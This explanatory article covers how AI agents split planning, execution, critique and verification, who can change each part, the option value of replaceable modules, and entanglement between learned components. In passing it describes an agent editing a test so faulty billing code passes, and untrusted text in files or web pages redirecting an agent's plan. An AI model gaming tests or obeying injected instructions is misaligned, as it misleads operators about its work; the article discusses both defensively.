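# Replaceable planners, critics and verifiers in AI agents, and what is lost when one model learns all three

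## What are planner, critic and verifier modules, and who can change them?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, sees the result, and continues until the task ends. A language model only takes in text and produces text. It keeps no memory from one call to the next, and it can request actions such as opening a file or running a command but can't carry them out. The software that carries out these requests, known as tool calls, is the harness, or scaffold. The harness also gives the model its instructions, manages its history and ends the run. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are prominent examples of agents that write and repair software.

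The vocabulary is still unsettled. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) began with a complaint that researchers at a large machine-learning conference could not agree on what "harness" and "scaffold" meant. Some people use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model. Others use "harness" for everything except the model. The wider sense is more useful for asking who can change what, and it matches Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, where evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

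*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), a controlled comparison of agents on medical tasks, formally defines the harness as three procedures. The first builds the context, the text that the model receives at a given step. The second executes the action that the model proposes and updates the record of the task. The third decides when to stop. In this definition, an agent is one model paired with one harness, and extra model calls, such as those to summarise old history, count as harness work even when the same model answers them.

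An agent usually involves two organisations. The developer trains the model and can change its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The operator deploys an agent built on that model and usually cannot retrain it. For example, a bank that runs a coding agent on its own software is an operator. It can rewrite prompts, withdraw tools and add checks, which are all part of the harness. It cannot change the weights unless they are public and it has the skill and hardware to retrain them, in which case it is also acting as a developer. Whether an operator can change one of the agent's functions therefore depends on whether that function is in the harness or the weights.

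### The parts, by what they receive and return

A module is a part of an agent that has a stated input and output and that an operator can replace without rebuilding the other parts. The planner receives a goal and returns steps. The executor receives a step and carries it out by calling tools or writing output. Popular agent frameworks rarely define these roles, so *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) defines them before listing the ways such systems fail. It also defines a verifier, which passively evaluates other agents' output, and a refiner, which modifies it.

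A critic, which is easy to confuse with a planner or a verifier, receives a plan or a result and returns comments that another part can use to improve it. A verifier receives the same material but returns a verdict, either accept or reject. The two differ mainly in what happens to their output. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), which proposes building checking into agents as a separate layer, requires that a verdict be binding and come from a different component than the one that did the work. A controller, which is ordinary program code, enforces the verdict. A comment that the working model may ignore does not count as a verdict. The paper also says that each verifier should inspect only one level of the task, so that a rejection shows where the fault arose. The number of rejections must be limited, and the agent declines to answer once it reaches that limit.

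By this standard, researchers' labels for their systems can be misleading. The critic in *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) works in a copy of the agent's environment, which it may read but must not alter. It returns a written critique, a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", and, if the verdict is "incorrect", a better next step in code. Although this resembles verification, the correction takes effect only if the agent follows it, because the harness delivers the critique and corrected step as a message with an instruction to run the step and carry on. *SWE-Critix* (2026), despite its name, describes a verifier, a model that receives the record of an attempted software repair, writes out its reasoning, and ends with a yes-or-no judgement on whether the attempt resolved the issue. In *BMW Agents* (2024), an earlier framework for automating office tasks, the verifier returns true or false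 on the finished work, and the surrounding code sends the workflow back to planning if the answer is false.

A verifier doesn't have to be a model. Afoud and Wu call a check written as program logic a gate, and a model that answers a single question a judge. A test suite is a gate. It needs no model call and gives the same result on the same input, but it will pass faulty work if its conditions don't cover the fault. A judge can be asked questions that no gate can express, such as whether an explanation fits the evidence. Its answer is binding because the controller enforces it, whether or not the judge is reliable, which is convenient for the designer but also risky.

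### A failing test in billing code

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a failing test in its billing code. A customer on a $30.00 monthly plan cancels with 21 of the month's 31 days left. The refund should be $20.32, but the code returns $20.33 because it calls a shared function that always rounds up. Four separate modules might divide the work as follows.

| Part | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
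| Planner | The request, the failing test, a list of files and tools | Four steps: reproduce the failure, find where the code rounds the refund, correct the rounding, run all the tests |
| Executor | One step, with access to the files | An edited file and the output of the commands it ran |
| Critic | The request and the edit | "The sales-tax code calls the same rounding function. Round inside the refund function instead." |
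| Verifier | The edited code and the full test suite | Reject: the refund test passes, but two sales-tax tests now fail |

Here the executor has changed the shared function to round to the nearest cent, which corrects the refund but makes the sales tax wrong. The verifier requires a repair to fix the failing test without breaking tests that passed before, which is also how SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of coding agents, grades solutions. So the harness undoes the edit and sends the step back, the executor moves the rounding into the refund function, and the whole suite passes. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent adapts a codebase to a new release of a library, patches too broadly, breaks the full suite, rolls back and makes a local fix.

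The example also shows why a company might want both kinds of checker. If it had only the critic, the executor could ignore the warning about sales tax. The test suite alone would block the edit but give little help in understanding the failure. A gate also has the weakness that Afoud and Wu describe. If the executor rewrites the refund test to expect $20.33, the suite passes and the customer still gets the wrong amount. The company has to keep the tests where the executor cannot change them.

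### Three degrees of separation

An agent can perform four functions without having four separate parts. Luo and colleagues note that the functions in their own scheme need not correspond to physically separate modules. The functions are more separate at run time in some agents than in others, and this affects how much an operator can change.

**The planner, critic and verifier can be separate programs or models** that pass text or files to each other. The planner need not be a language model. In LLM+P, for example, a conventional planning engine computes the plan. The operator can replace any component with another that accepts the same input and returns the same kind of output. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) gives this as one reason to make the judge of a plan a separate agent from the planner, because users can then substitute another judge model.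 Claude Code is a commercial example. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration* documentation page, its `opusplan` setting uses the model Opus for planning and then switches to Sonnet, a cheaper model, for execution.

Operators of Claude Code can also attach their own verifiers through hooks, which are commands, prompts to a model or small agents that run automatically at fixed points. A hook can deny a tool call before it runs or stop the model from ending its turn, so the billing company could require the test suite to pass before the model finishes. Administrators can set hooks that ordinary users cannot turn off. Anthropic warns that one of the filters that decide when a hook runs is only best-effort, and recommends the permission system for actions that must always be blocked.

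Only the developer can change the models themselves. The company can replace Opus with a different planner, but it cannot retrain Opus to plan refunds better. Using separate models also does not guarantee that they see different information. Anthropic explains in its advice on usage limits that Claude Code keeps the conversation when it switches from Opus to Sonnet, so Sonnet still sees everything Opus produced. Afoud and Wu's full design is much stricter. The planner never reads the output of execution, the executor reads only its own subtask and the checks and past failures for that subtask, and a judge reads the work and the matching specification but no transcript. Their pilot did not yet include these restrictions.

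**One model under several prompts.** The harness calls the same model with instructions first to plan, then to execute, then to find fault. In Afoud and Wu's pilot, a small model of eight billion parameters both produced the work and judged it. Their definition of a distinct component allows this if the judging call receives restricted input, though they would prefer a separate model. The operator can rewrite each prompt, choose what each call receives, change the order of the calls and make a verdict binding. In many harnesses, the operator can also switch one of the calls to another model by changing a line of configuration, which makes the arrangement one of separate models. As long as a single model answers all the calls, however, its developer controls the weights behind every role. A new version of the model changes the billing agent's planner, executor and critic at once, even if the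 operator wanted only a better planner.

**When one model works in a single stream**, it plans, acts and checks in one continuous run of text, with no fixed boundaries between these functions. ReAct, the pattern behind many agents, alternates a written thought with an action and the resulting observation. Afoud and Wu count four responsibilities that it combines in one model and one prompt: choosing a strategy, choosing each action, formatting the action, and judging whether the result is good enough. In the billing case, a single transcript would show the model reading the test, suspecting the rounding, editing the shared function, running the suite, noticing the sales-tax failures, reverting, editing again and reporting success. A reader could label the planning and the checking in that transcript, but the operator would still have no interface for plugging in a different planner.

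Anthropic's advice on its Fable models, which it describes as the most capable in Claude Code, assumes this arrangement. It advises users to describe the outcome and let the model plan the path, and says they can usually leave out reminders to test or check. The operator still controls the instructions, tools, permissions and budget, and can choose or replace the model as a whole. The operator can also add an external verifier, such as a hook or a test suite that runs before anyone merges the code. But this doesn't replace the model's own checking, which happens inside the stream. Only the developer can retrain the model to change when it checks its work, how thoroughly it does so, and what it treats as finished.

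Claude Code supports `opusplan`, hooks and a Fable model working alone, so how separate the planner, critic and verifier are depends on the deployment, and sometimes differs between them within one deployment. For example, a company may have a fully separate verifier but a planner it cannot change.

### Inside or outside the weights

A survey of the field puts the contrast into two formulas. Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, describe a move from "pipeline-based" to "model-native" agents, and name large-scale reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, as its central driver. In a pipeline the agent's action is

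a = f_pipeline(π_θ)

The letter θ (theta) stands for the model's weights. π_θ (pi) is the model's policy, meaning the rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for a given input, and the subscript indicates that the weights determine this rule. f_pipeline is the logic that people have written around the model, whether as workflow code or as prompts, and a is the action that finally results. The pipeline may call the model once or twenty times, discard what it returns, or pass it to a test suite first. For the model-native agent Sang and colleagues write

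π_agent ≡ π_θ

where π_agent is the policy of the agent as a whole and the sign ≡ means "is identical to". The model maps the state of the task, s, directly to an action, which they write as π_θ(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. Training adjusts θ so that these actions serve the task.

An operator can open and edit f_pipeline, which consists of text and code. In the billing pipeline, "reject unless the whole suite passes" is a line in a file that anyone with access can read, make stricter or delete. The model-native agent instead has a learned tendency to run the suite before stopping, so the operator has no such line to edit.

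The formulas do not exactly match the three degrees of separation. Sang and colleagues count prompts as part of the pipeline, so a ReAct agent that plans only because its prompt tells it to falls under the first formula, even though everything happens in a single stream. The operator who wrote that prompt can remove it. If the developer has instead trained the planning into θ, the agent may produce the same transcript, but the operator has no planning prompt to remove.

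The identity in the second formula, π_agent ≡ π_θ, is also an idealisation, because every deployed agent has some harness. In a later survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) observe that training planning and verification into a model does not eliminate the harness. Wang and colleagues ran five models with public weights under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks. The harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variation in outcomes, though these were small and mid-sized models and the share may differ for frontier models. Sang and colleagues write that models absorb these functions "progressively", which suggests that the identity describes the end point of a trend.

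Developers move functions into θ mainly by end-to-end training, which adjusts one model on whole tasks so that it learns planning, acting and checking together. In the billing case, the model would attempt the entire repair many times, and each update would change the same weights. Developers would have no separate planner or verifier to correct.

The usual signal for this is an outcome reward, which scores only the final result of a task. For example, a run might get one point if the full test suite passes and none if it fails. *Group-Reflective Self-Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such a reward does not identify which decision was responsible for the result. If the run succeeds, a well-judged rollback and a pointless file search get the same credit.

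Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the recorded behaviour of another model or system, the teacher. The teacher can be a set of separate agents. Sang and colleagues describe two projects, MAGDi and Chain-of-Agents, that recorded several agents working together, then trained a single model on the records. That model could then do the coordinated work without the outside workflow. Luo and colleagues use "distillation" more broadly, to cover knowledge that ends up in reusable files or in the harness as well as in weights. An operator can still open and edit the files and the harness.

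## What does an operator gain when one module can be replaced?

If the billing company's planner, executor, critic and verifier are separate modules, the company can swap in a better module, harden one against a known failure, test one alone, locate a fault, and roll one back. All of this depends on a stable interface between the modules.

### Five operations on the billing agent

If the planner keeps missing other code that calls the function it wants to change, the company can switch to a stronger planning model, provided that the new model returns steps in a form the executor can follow. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, a system that makes this kind of interface explicit. Its parts exchange structured data under fixed variable names, so a later part can find an earlier part's output whichever model produced it. Replacing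 a module can also save money. VeriMAP's executor receives only one narrow subtask at a time, and Xu and colleagues used a small, cheap model for it.

Hardening means changing one part so that a failure the company has already seen becomes less likely or impossible. After the sales-tax mistake, the company could add a rule to the verifier that any edit to the shared rounding function must pass the tests of all the code that calls it. It could also remove the executor's permission to write to the test files. Each change takes a few lines in the harness, and neither requires a better model. An operator of a single-stream agent could add the same defences outside the model, but could only ask the model, in a prompt, to stop editing the shared function.

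To test the verifier without a planner or an executor, the company could run it on 200 old edits, 100 of them known to be faulty. If it flags 80 of the faulty edits and 10 of the sound ones, its recall, the share of faulty edits it flags, is 80%. Its precision, the share of flagged edits that are faulty, is 89%. *Meta-Agent* (Xu and Tai, 2026) applies the same idea to a system that designs a new team of agents for each task. The system tests every agent on representative inputs before adding it to the team, but a model simulates these tests, so a pass is only as trustworthy as the simulation.

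Meta-Agent also classifies faults by where they arise. A local fault arises in the part that failed, although its input was correct. An upstream fault arises in an earlier part whose output the failing part relied on. A structural fault lies in how the work is divided among the parts. In Xu and Tai's coding example, a function should return true if any two numbers are closer together than a threshold, but the code tests for "less than or equal to". If the analysis of the specification left out the strict inequality, the system reruns the part that produced the analysis. If the analysis included it but the code writer didn't implement it, the system reruns only the code writer.

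The company can sort the billing failure in the same way. If the plan told the executor to correct the shared function, the fault is upstream of the executor. If the plan said to round inside the refund function and the executor edited the shared one instead, the fault is local to the executor. If no part was responsible for checking what else calls the function, the company has to change how it divides the work among the parts. The company can tell these cases apart because it has a record of what each part received and returned, though someone or something still has to read that record correctly.

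If the new planner writes worse plans for refunds, the company can roll back to the old one and keep any improvements it has since made to the verifier. To do this, it needs a copy of the old configuration, and the developer must still offer the old model.

### What the choice is worth

In *Design Rules* (2000), a study of how the computer industry came to build machines from interchangeable parts, Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark put a value on the choice to replace a module. They treated each module as an option in the financial sense, a right to act without an obligation to do so. The owner of a modular design can replace a part if a better one appears, and otherwise keep the existing one. *Strategic Technical Debt* (2026), a paper on software economics, still credits them with showing that modularity creates a portfolio of such options.

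The simplest version of the calculation needs only one random variable. Let X be the change in value that a redesign of the agent brings, measured, say, in staff hours saved per month. The company doesn't know X before it tries the redesign. Assume that X has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ (sigma), so that the redesign is as likely to do harm as good. A company that had to accept every redesign would gain nothing on average. A company that keeps a redesign only when it is better receives X when X is positive and 0 otherwise, and its expected gain is

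E[max(X, 0)] = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.40σ

Now split the agent into three modules, a planner, an executor and a verifier, whose separate contributions add up to X. If they are independent and have equal variance, each has variance σ²/3 and standard deviation σ/√3. The company decides on each module separately, so its expected gain is

3 × 0.40 × σ/√3 = √3 × 0.40σ ≈ 0.69σ

If σ is 100 hours a month, the company gains about 40 hours from redesigning the agent as a whole and about 69 from redesigning it module by module. The extra 29 hours come from redesigns that mix good and bad changes. Suppose a new planner would save 50 hours, a new executor would lose 30 and a new verifier would lose 40. Together they would lose 20 hours, so the company would reject the whole redesign, but if it can replace modules separately, it can adopt only the planner and save 50 hours.

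Testing more candidates increases the gain. *Valuing modularity as a real option* (Gamba and Fusari, 2009) describes Baldwin and Clark's model, in which designers make several attempts at a module and consider only the best one for adoption. With two independent candidates, the factor of 0.40 rises to 0.68. Testing two complete redesigns is therefore worth about as much as testing one candidate for each of three modules, and testing two candidates for each of the three modules is worth about 1.18σ. These figures leave out the cost of building and testing the candidates, which could easily be higher for six module candidates than for one complete redesign.

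Rodrigues and Armada (2006), in *The Valuation of Modular Projects*, list the original model's assumptions: each module's value is normally distributed, with a variance proportional to its number of design tasks; the modules are uncorrelated; and splitting the design does not change the distribution of the total value. They accept that these assumptions make the model tractable but object that real modules are correlated with each other and with the system as a whole.

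Correlation between modules reduces the gain from choosing them separately. If every pair of modules has correlation ρ (rho) and the variance of the total stays at σ², the factor of √3 becomes √(3/(1 + 2ρ)). At ρ = 0.5 the factor is only 1.22, and the expected gain is 0.49σ. At ρ = 1 the advantage disappears, because the three modules always get better or worse together and a bad package never contains a good module. An operator that buys its planner, executor and verifier from one developer, and upgrades all three when that developer releases a new model, may be closer to this case than one would guess from its configuration file.

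Additivity is also a strong assumption. A better planner may be worth nothing until the company has an executor that can carry out its plans, so the value of one replacement can depend on another. Interfaces can also change. Cai and Sullivan point out in *A Value-Oriented Theory of Modularity in Design* that Baldwin and Clark's model left the indirect effects of a change out of the cost of switching a module. If a new planner writes longer steps, for example, the company may have to rewrite the executor's prompt and then adjust a check that relied on the old wording. Independence is doubtful from the start for learned modules that read each other's output.

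An operator also has to know which version is better. If its evaluation has a correlation of r with the true value of the change, the expected gain is r times what it would be with a perfect evaluation, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the value of having the choice. For the billing company, a good set of old edits with known faults may therefore be worth as much as a new model to test on it.

Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, say that a module's net value depends on its technical potential (which corresponds to σ), the cost of running independent experiments on it, and its visibility, meaning how much other modules depend on its design decisions. They subtract the cost of creating the modular architecture from the sum over all modules. Gamba and Fusari add that this cost usually grows with the number of modules, since more parts need more rules to fit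 them together. The gain in the simple model grows only with the square root of that number. A third module adds about 0.13σ and a fourth about 0.11σ, so if each additional interface costs 0.12σ to design and maintain, the company should stop at three modules.

An operator can't get σ for a billing agent's planner from a market price. Rodrigues and Armada report that when other researchers applied the model to software, the main difficulty was estimating each module's technical uncertainty. The calculation helps explain where the value of replaceable parts comes from and what would destroy it, but it is not much use as a forecast for a particular agent.

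### Exchanges that researchers carried out

*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* gives an unusually clean example of replacing one module. The researchers took 100 recordings of people carrying out household tasks in a simulator, 1,408 actions in total, and marked by hand which actions were unnecessary or contradictory and where one was missing. A judge model then flagged the errors it found in each sequence and gave reasons, so it served as both verifier and critic. A planner model applied the corrections, and the two repeated the process until the judge found no more errors or five rounds had passed. The researchers tried the same four models as judge and as planner.

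| Judge | Recall, one pass | Precision, one pass | Recall over several rounds, by planner | Precision over several rounds, by planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 80% | 93% | 85–90% | 80–91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% | 62–68% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% | 84–89% | 96–99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 85% | 75–81% | 89–93% |

A baseline of hand-written rules caught only 22% of real errors in one pass, with a precision of 71%. The choice among the models is less obvious. For every 100 real errors, o4-mini catches 80 in one pass and raises about six false alarms, while DeepSeek-R1 catches 68 and raises none. A company that pays for each wrong refund would probably prefer o4-mini. If a false alarm stops a nightly release and wakes an engineer, DeepSeek-R1 may be the better choice. The operator can choose either one without changing the planner.

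Repeating the exchange helped Gemini 2.5 most. The researchers report a general 5–10% improvement in recall, but DeepSeek-R1 gained nothing from further rounds with any planner. Each judge's scores also changed with its planner, an early sign that the parts were not independent. The ranking of the judges is of little use today because the models are old and the data come from one simulator, with one set of human labels.

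In VeriMAP, Xu and colleagues tested a replaceable planner by changing the model that wrote the plans while keeping the small model GPT-4o-mini as the executor. The five test sets cover questions that require combining several documents (MultiHopRAG), short programs (HumanEval), harder programs (BigCodeBench-Hard), school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (Olympiads). The last column is the unweighted average of the other five.

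| Planner | MultiHopRAG | HumanEval | BigCodeBench-Hard | GSM8K | Olympiads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.2% | 93.9% | 40.5% | 93.6% | 41.2% | 69.5% |
| o3 | 55.8% | 89.0% | 40.5% | 95.6% | 68.4% | 69.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.6% | 87.6% | 32.4% | 95.6% | 47.7% | 65.6% |

Replacing GPT-4.1 with o3 as the planner made almost no difference on average, but o3 scored 27 points higher on competition mathematics and 22 points lower on the document questions. An operator that used the better planner for each kind of task would average 75.3%, more than five points above using either planner for everything. That figure is somewhat inflated because the better planner was chosen using the same tasks on which it was scored, but the two large gaps are unlikely to be noise. An operator would need to compare the planners on each kind of task to find this gain, since their overall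 averages are almost the same.

The same experiment shows that a modular agent can be worse than a single model. Claude Sonnet 4 working alone, in the ReAct pattern, answered 84.4% of the document questions. As the planner for a weaker executor, it got 64.6%. Xu and colleagues suggest that when a model already does very well on a task, writing a good plan for others may be harder than solving the problem. An operator with both arrangements available would choose Sonnet alone for those questions, but Rodrigues and Armada argue that the value of having that choice should not count in favour of modularity, because it comes from having two whole systems to choose between.

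Xu and Tai present their model replacement in Meta-Agent as a change of executor, but they also state that they replaced GPT-4o-mini with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in all components, so the planner and verifier changed too. The average score on six tests of coding, mathematics and reading rose from 82.7 to 87.9, and no test got worse. The largest rise was in difficult mathematics, from 69.6 to 84.0. We can't tell from these runs which component produced the improvement. The result does support the claim that the same construction procedure worked with a second model without re-tuning, though each test was run only once.

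They did separate the parts in another experiment, removing one stage of the construction process at a time and measuring performance on DROP, a reading test that involves some arithmetic. The score fell by 3.5 points without planning and by 7.1 without verification. An operator can use the same method to find out which parts are worth paying for, although the lost points also include any help the missing part gave the others.

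Coding tools were already separating planning from editing in 2024. Aider, an open-source coding assistant, has an "architect" mode in which one model describes a solution in prose and another turns it into exact file changes. Aider split the work because a model could be good at solving a programming problem but bad at producing edits in the required format. According to the AI Agent Knowledge Base, a wiki on agents, users could pair an architect such as Claude Sonnet or OpenAI's o1-preview with an editor such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek, and the arrangement reached 85% on Aider's own code-editing benchmark, its highest score. Measuring how much the second model contributed would require comparing that result with each architect's score when it edits the files itself.

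### Hardening the verifier and the planner

VeriMAP also comes close to a measured case of hardening. Xu and colleagues compared three versions of the system, all with GPT-4.1 as the planner and GPT-4o-mini as the executor. The first had no verifier. The second had a general-purpose verifier, a model with tool access that judged whether the output satisfied the subtask's instruction. In the third, the full system, the planner wrote acceptance checks for each subtask, some as short Python programs and some as questions for a model, and the verifier rejected any output that failed a check.

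The agent solved 28.4% of the harder programming tasks both with and without the general-purpose verifier, and 40.5% with specific checks. On competition mathematics, the three scores were 21.4%, 29.0% and 41.2%. In the billing case, general-purpose verification means asking a model whether the refund code looks right, while a specific check tests that a cancellation with 21 of 31 days left returns $20.32.

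Most of the improvement on the programming tasks came from replanning after a rejection. When only one plan was allowed, specific checks raised the score only from 28.4% to 31.1%. The rest of the gain came when the planner could read the record of failed checks and write a new plan. The hardened verifier's benefit therefore depended mostly on a planner that could use its error messages. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of one module, because the planner had to write the checks and set the format of each output as well as divide up the task.

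Specific checks did worse than the general-purpose verifier only on the document questions. With o3 as the planner, the score was 55.8% with specific checks and 65.8% with the general-purpose verifier. With Claude Sonnet 4, it was 64.6% and 79.0%. Both versions had to plan, so the difficulty of planning can't explain this gap by itself. The strict rule for combining checks may be part of the reason. Nearly all the checks on these questions were questions for a model, about seven per task with GPT-4.1 as the planner. If each of seven checks wrongly rejects sound work one time in twenty, about 30% of sound results will get at least one rejection. A company that adds checks after every incident could run into the same problem.

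An operator can also harden a planner by restricting what it reads. In designs such as CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, the planner works from the user's request and never reads untrusted data, so text that the agent reads later, in a web page or a customer's message, cannot rewrite the plan. This protection comes from the boundary between the parts and doesn't depend on the planner recognising a suspicious instruction. A model that reads, plans and acts in one stream has no such boundary, because everything it reads enters the context from which it chooses its next step.

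The billing company could use this separation for an agent that answers refund requests. The planner would fix the steps in advance: look up the customer's plan, calculate the refund, and send the amount for approval. Another part would read the customer's message and extract the cancellation date. If it extracted the wrong date, the agent would carry out the correct steps using that date, so the company would also want to check the date against its own records.

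The restriction works less well for repairing the rounding code, because the planner needs information from the files showing that the sales-tax code calls the same function. If the company treats the files as untrusted, the planner can't read them and has to plan for the problem in advance or leave the task unfinished. Treating them as trusted lets the planner read them, but the protection then no longer covers anything that someone else has written into the code.

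## Does replacing one learned module leave the others unaffected?

Replacing one learned module usually affects the others. Much of a module's input in an agent comes from other modules, so a new planner can change how well an unchanged executor or verifier works. The option calculation for the billing company started by assuming that each module contributes independently. Engineers who maintained machine-learning systems had reasons to doubt that assumption well before anyone built agents from language models.

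### What "Changing Anything Changes Everything" covered

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, 2015) explains why machine learning systems are quick to build but expensive to maintain. Programmers use "technical debt" to mean work that a team avoids now and has to make up for later.

Part of the debt arises because learned components lack firm boundaries. A programmer can specify a rounding function completely (take an amount, return the nearest cent), then swap in any function that meets the specification without affecting the code that calls it. Developers use machine learning when they can't write such a specification, because the behaviour they want depends on data. Nobody can fully specify what makes a good plan for repairing billing code. The company can require numbered steps, but two planners that return numbered steps may give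 the executor very different work.

Sculley and colleagues called the result entanglement and summarized it as the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a model uses price, subscription length and number of complaints to predict which customers will cancel. If the company changes how it records complaints and retrains the model, the weights on price and subscription length can change too, because the model learned to use the three signals together. Adding or removing a signal can have the same effect. The principle also covers the settings that control training, how a team samples and selects data, and the threshold at which training stops.

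CACE was therefore about the inputs, settings and data of a learned system. It was based on engineering experience, without measurements, and the claim that the other weights "may all change" doesn't specify how much. Applying CACE to agents extends it to a different mechanism. When the billing company replaces its planner, it doesn't retrain the executor, so the executor's weights stay the same and only the text it receives changes.

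The 2015 paper also discusses models that use each other's output, which is closer to how agents work. If an input signal has always been wrong in the same way, the model that uses it has probably learned to compensate, and the compensation causes errors when another team corrects the signal. In an agent, the compensation is often in a prompt. Suppose the company's old planner always added a pointless last step, so an engineer told the executor to skip the last step. If a better planner replaces the old one, the executor will skip a step that matters, perhaps running the full test suite.

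In a correction cascade, a team builds up such compensation in layers. It has a model for problem A and needs to solve a slightly different problem, A′, so it trains a small second model to correct the first one's output, which is quicker than starting again. For problem A″, it adds a third model to correct the second. Each correction fits the errors of the model below it, so improving any one model can make the whole system worse. Sculley and colleagues called this an improvement deadlock. *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a counterpart in agents, the prompt cascade, in which a team keeps adding local instructions, such as "do not promise refunds", until nobody can safely edit the prompt. The paper suggests moving some of these instructions into ordinary code.

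Most of the remedies in the 2015 paper have drawbacks. A team can avoid a cascade by teaching the original model to tell the cases apart, or by doing the extra work of building a separate model for A′. It can keep a frozen copy of an unstable signal until it has tested the new version, although the copy may become outdated. Access controls can prevent other systems from using a model's output without its owners' knowledge. For entanglement, Sculley and colleagues proposed monitoring changes in predictions for each type of case, or isolating models and combining their outputs in an ensemble.

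The members of an ensemble are also entangled, because ensembles often work well only when their members make different mistakes. Suppose the billing company tests two verifiers on 100 faulty edits and rejects an edit if either verifier rejects it. Each verifier misses 20 edits, but only 4 of these are the same, so 4 get through. The company then replaces one verifier with a better one that misses only 10. If the other verifier misses the same 10, then 10 faulty edits get through instead of 4.

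Writers on agents have since adopted these categories. *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (2026) lists undeclared consumers, agents that use another agent's output without a stated interface. Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents and surveyed 80 more for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026). They reversed the principle to "change nothing, change everything", because a provider's model update can alter an agent's planning and tool use even if the team changes none of its own code, prompts or tools.

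### Correct repairs that made captions worse

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, measured what happens to a system when one part improves. Their system captioned photographs using three separately trained parts. A detector listed words from a 1,000-word vocabulary for what it recognised in the image. A language model, much simpler than those in today's agents, turned the words into 500 likely captions without access to the image. A reranker then compared the captions with the image and picked one.

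Building a better version of each part would have taken a lot of engineering, so the researchers paid online workers to correct each part's output instead. The workers fixed the detector's word lists, removed captions that made no sense or weren't fluent, and chose the best of the reranker's top ten captions. The rest of the system then ran on the corrected output, and workers judged the final captions for 1,000 images.

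| Output that people repaired | Satisfactory captions | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Detector | 68.0% | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% |

The system's designers had expected improving the detector to help more than improving the reranker, but it didn't. The three separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 that the repairs achieved together. Results on individual images show that the parts weren't independent, although these totals alone might suggest they were.

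One image showed a teddy bear wearing glasses, and the detector's word list wrongly included "computer". The repair removed that word and left only the prominent things in the picture. But the language model had learned which captions are likely, so it gave a low probability to any sentence about a teddy bear wearing glasses. It produced a caption about a person instead, which was worse than the caption the system had written from the faulty list. The wrong word had apparently prevented this mistake, and the language model could not rule out a person without access to the image.

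Correcting the activities in the word lists caused similar trouble, with the language model sometimes producing captions such as "A woman holding an office". Correcting only the objects raised the share of satisfactory captions to 69.1%, while correcting both objects and activities gave 68.0%. The difference is only 11 images, so it may be due to chance.

Errors were also hard to trace to a single part. One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the picture. The detector had listed the word with a low score, the language model had put it in an implausible sentence, and the reranker had chosen that sentence. Meta-Agent's division of faults into local and upstream doesn't fit this case well, since all three parts contributed to the error. Nushi and colleagues recommend testing combinations of repairs, because repairing one of two entangled parts may help little until the other is repaired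 too.

### Improvements that defeat themselves

In the captioning experiment, the later parts never had a chance to adapt to the better input. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, asked whether retraining them would solve the problem. Let v be an upstream model and w a downstream model that uses its output. A developer replaces v with v′ and then retrains w in the same way as before, which gives w′. If ℓ is the error on a fixed test, so that lower is better, the change is a self-defeating improvement when

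ℓ_v(v′) ≤ ℓ_v(v), but ℓ_w(w′) > ℓ_w(w)

for at least one downstream model. Because w has had the chance to adapt, this is a demanding definition. An operator that puts a new planner in front of an executor it can't retrain may also suffer losses that retraining would have cured.

To explain how this can happen, Wu and colleagues split the downstream error into three parts. Write w∘v for the downstream model working on v's output. Let w\* be the best possible model for the downstream task, w† the best possible model that has to work with v's output, and w†_H the best one within the type of model that the developer has chosen, H. Then, on average over the data,

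ℓ(w∘v) − ℓ(w\*) = [ℓ(w†∘v) − ℓ(w\*)] + [ℓ(w†_H∘v) − ℓ(w†∘v)] + [ℓ(w∘v) − ℓ(w†_H∘v)]

The first bracket is the upstream error, the loss that remains even if the downstream model uses its input perfectly. It can rise when the upstream test measures the wrong thing. For example, a model that gets better at separating cats from dogs may start to represent all dogs alike, so a downstream model can't use its output to tell breeds apart. The next bracket is the approximation error, which rises when the type of downstream model is too simple to use the better input. The last is the estimation error, which rises when a good downstream model exists but the developer has too little training data to find it.

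In the billing agent, a new planner might write shorter, clearer plans that no longer mention which other code calls the rounding function. That would be an upstream error. If the plans were better but the small executor couldn't follow them, that would be an approximation error. If the executor could learn to follow them but the developer had only a handful of examples to train it on, that would be an estimation error.

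With two upstream models, u and v, a further source of error appears. The best version of v depends on u, so write v†_u for the best v given u. The upstream error then splits again:

[ℓ(w†∘(u,v)) − ℓ(w†∘(u,v†_u))] + [ℓ(w†∘(u,v†_u)) − ℓ(w\*)]

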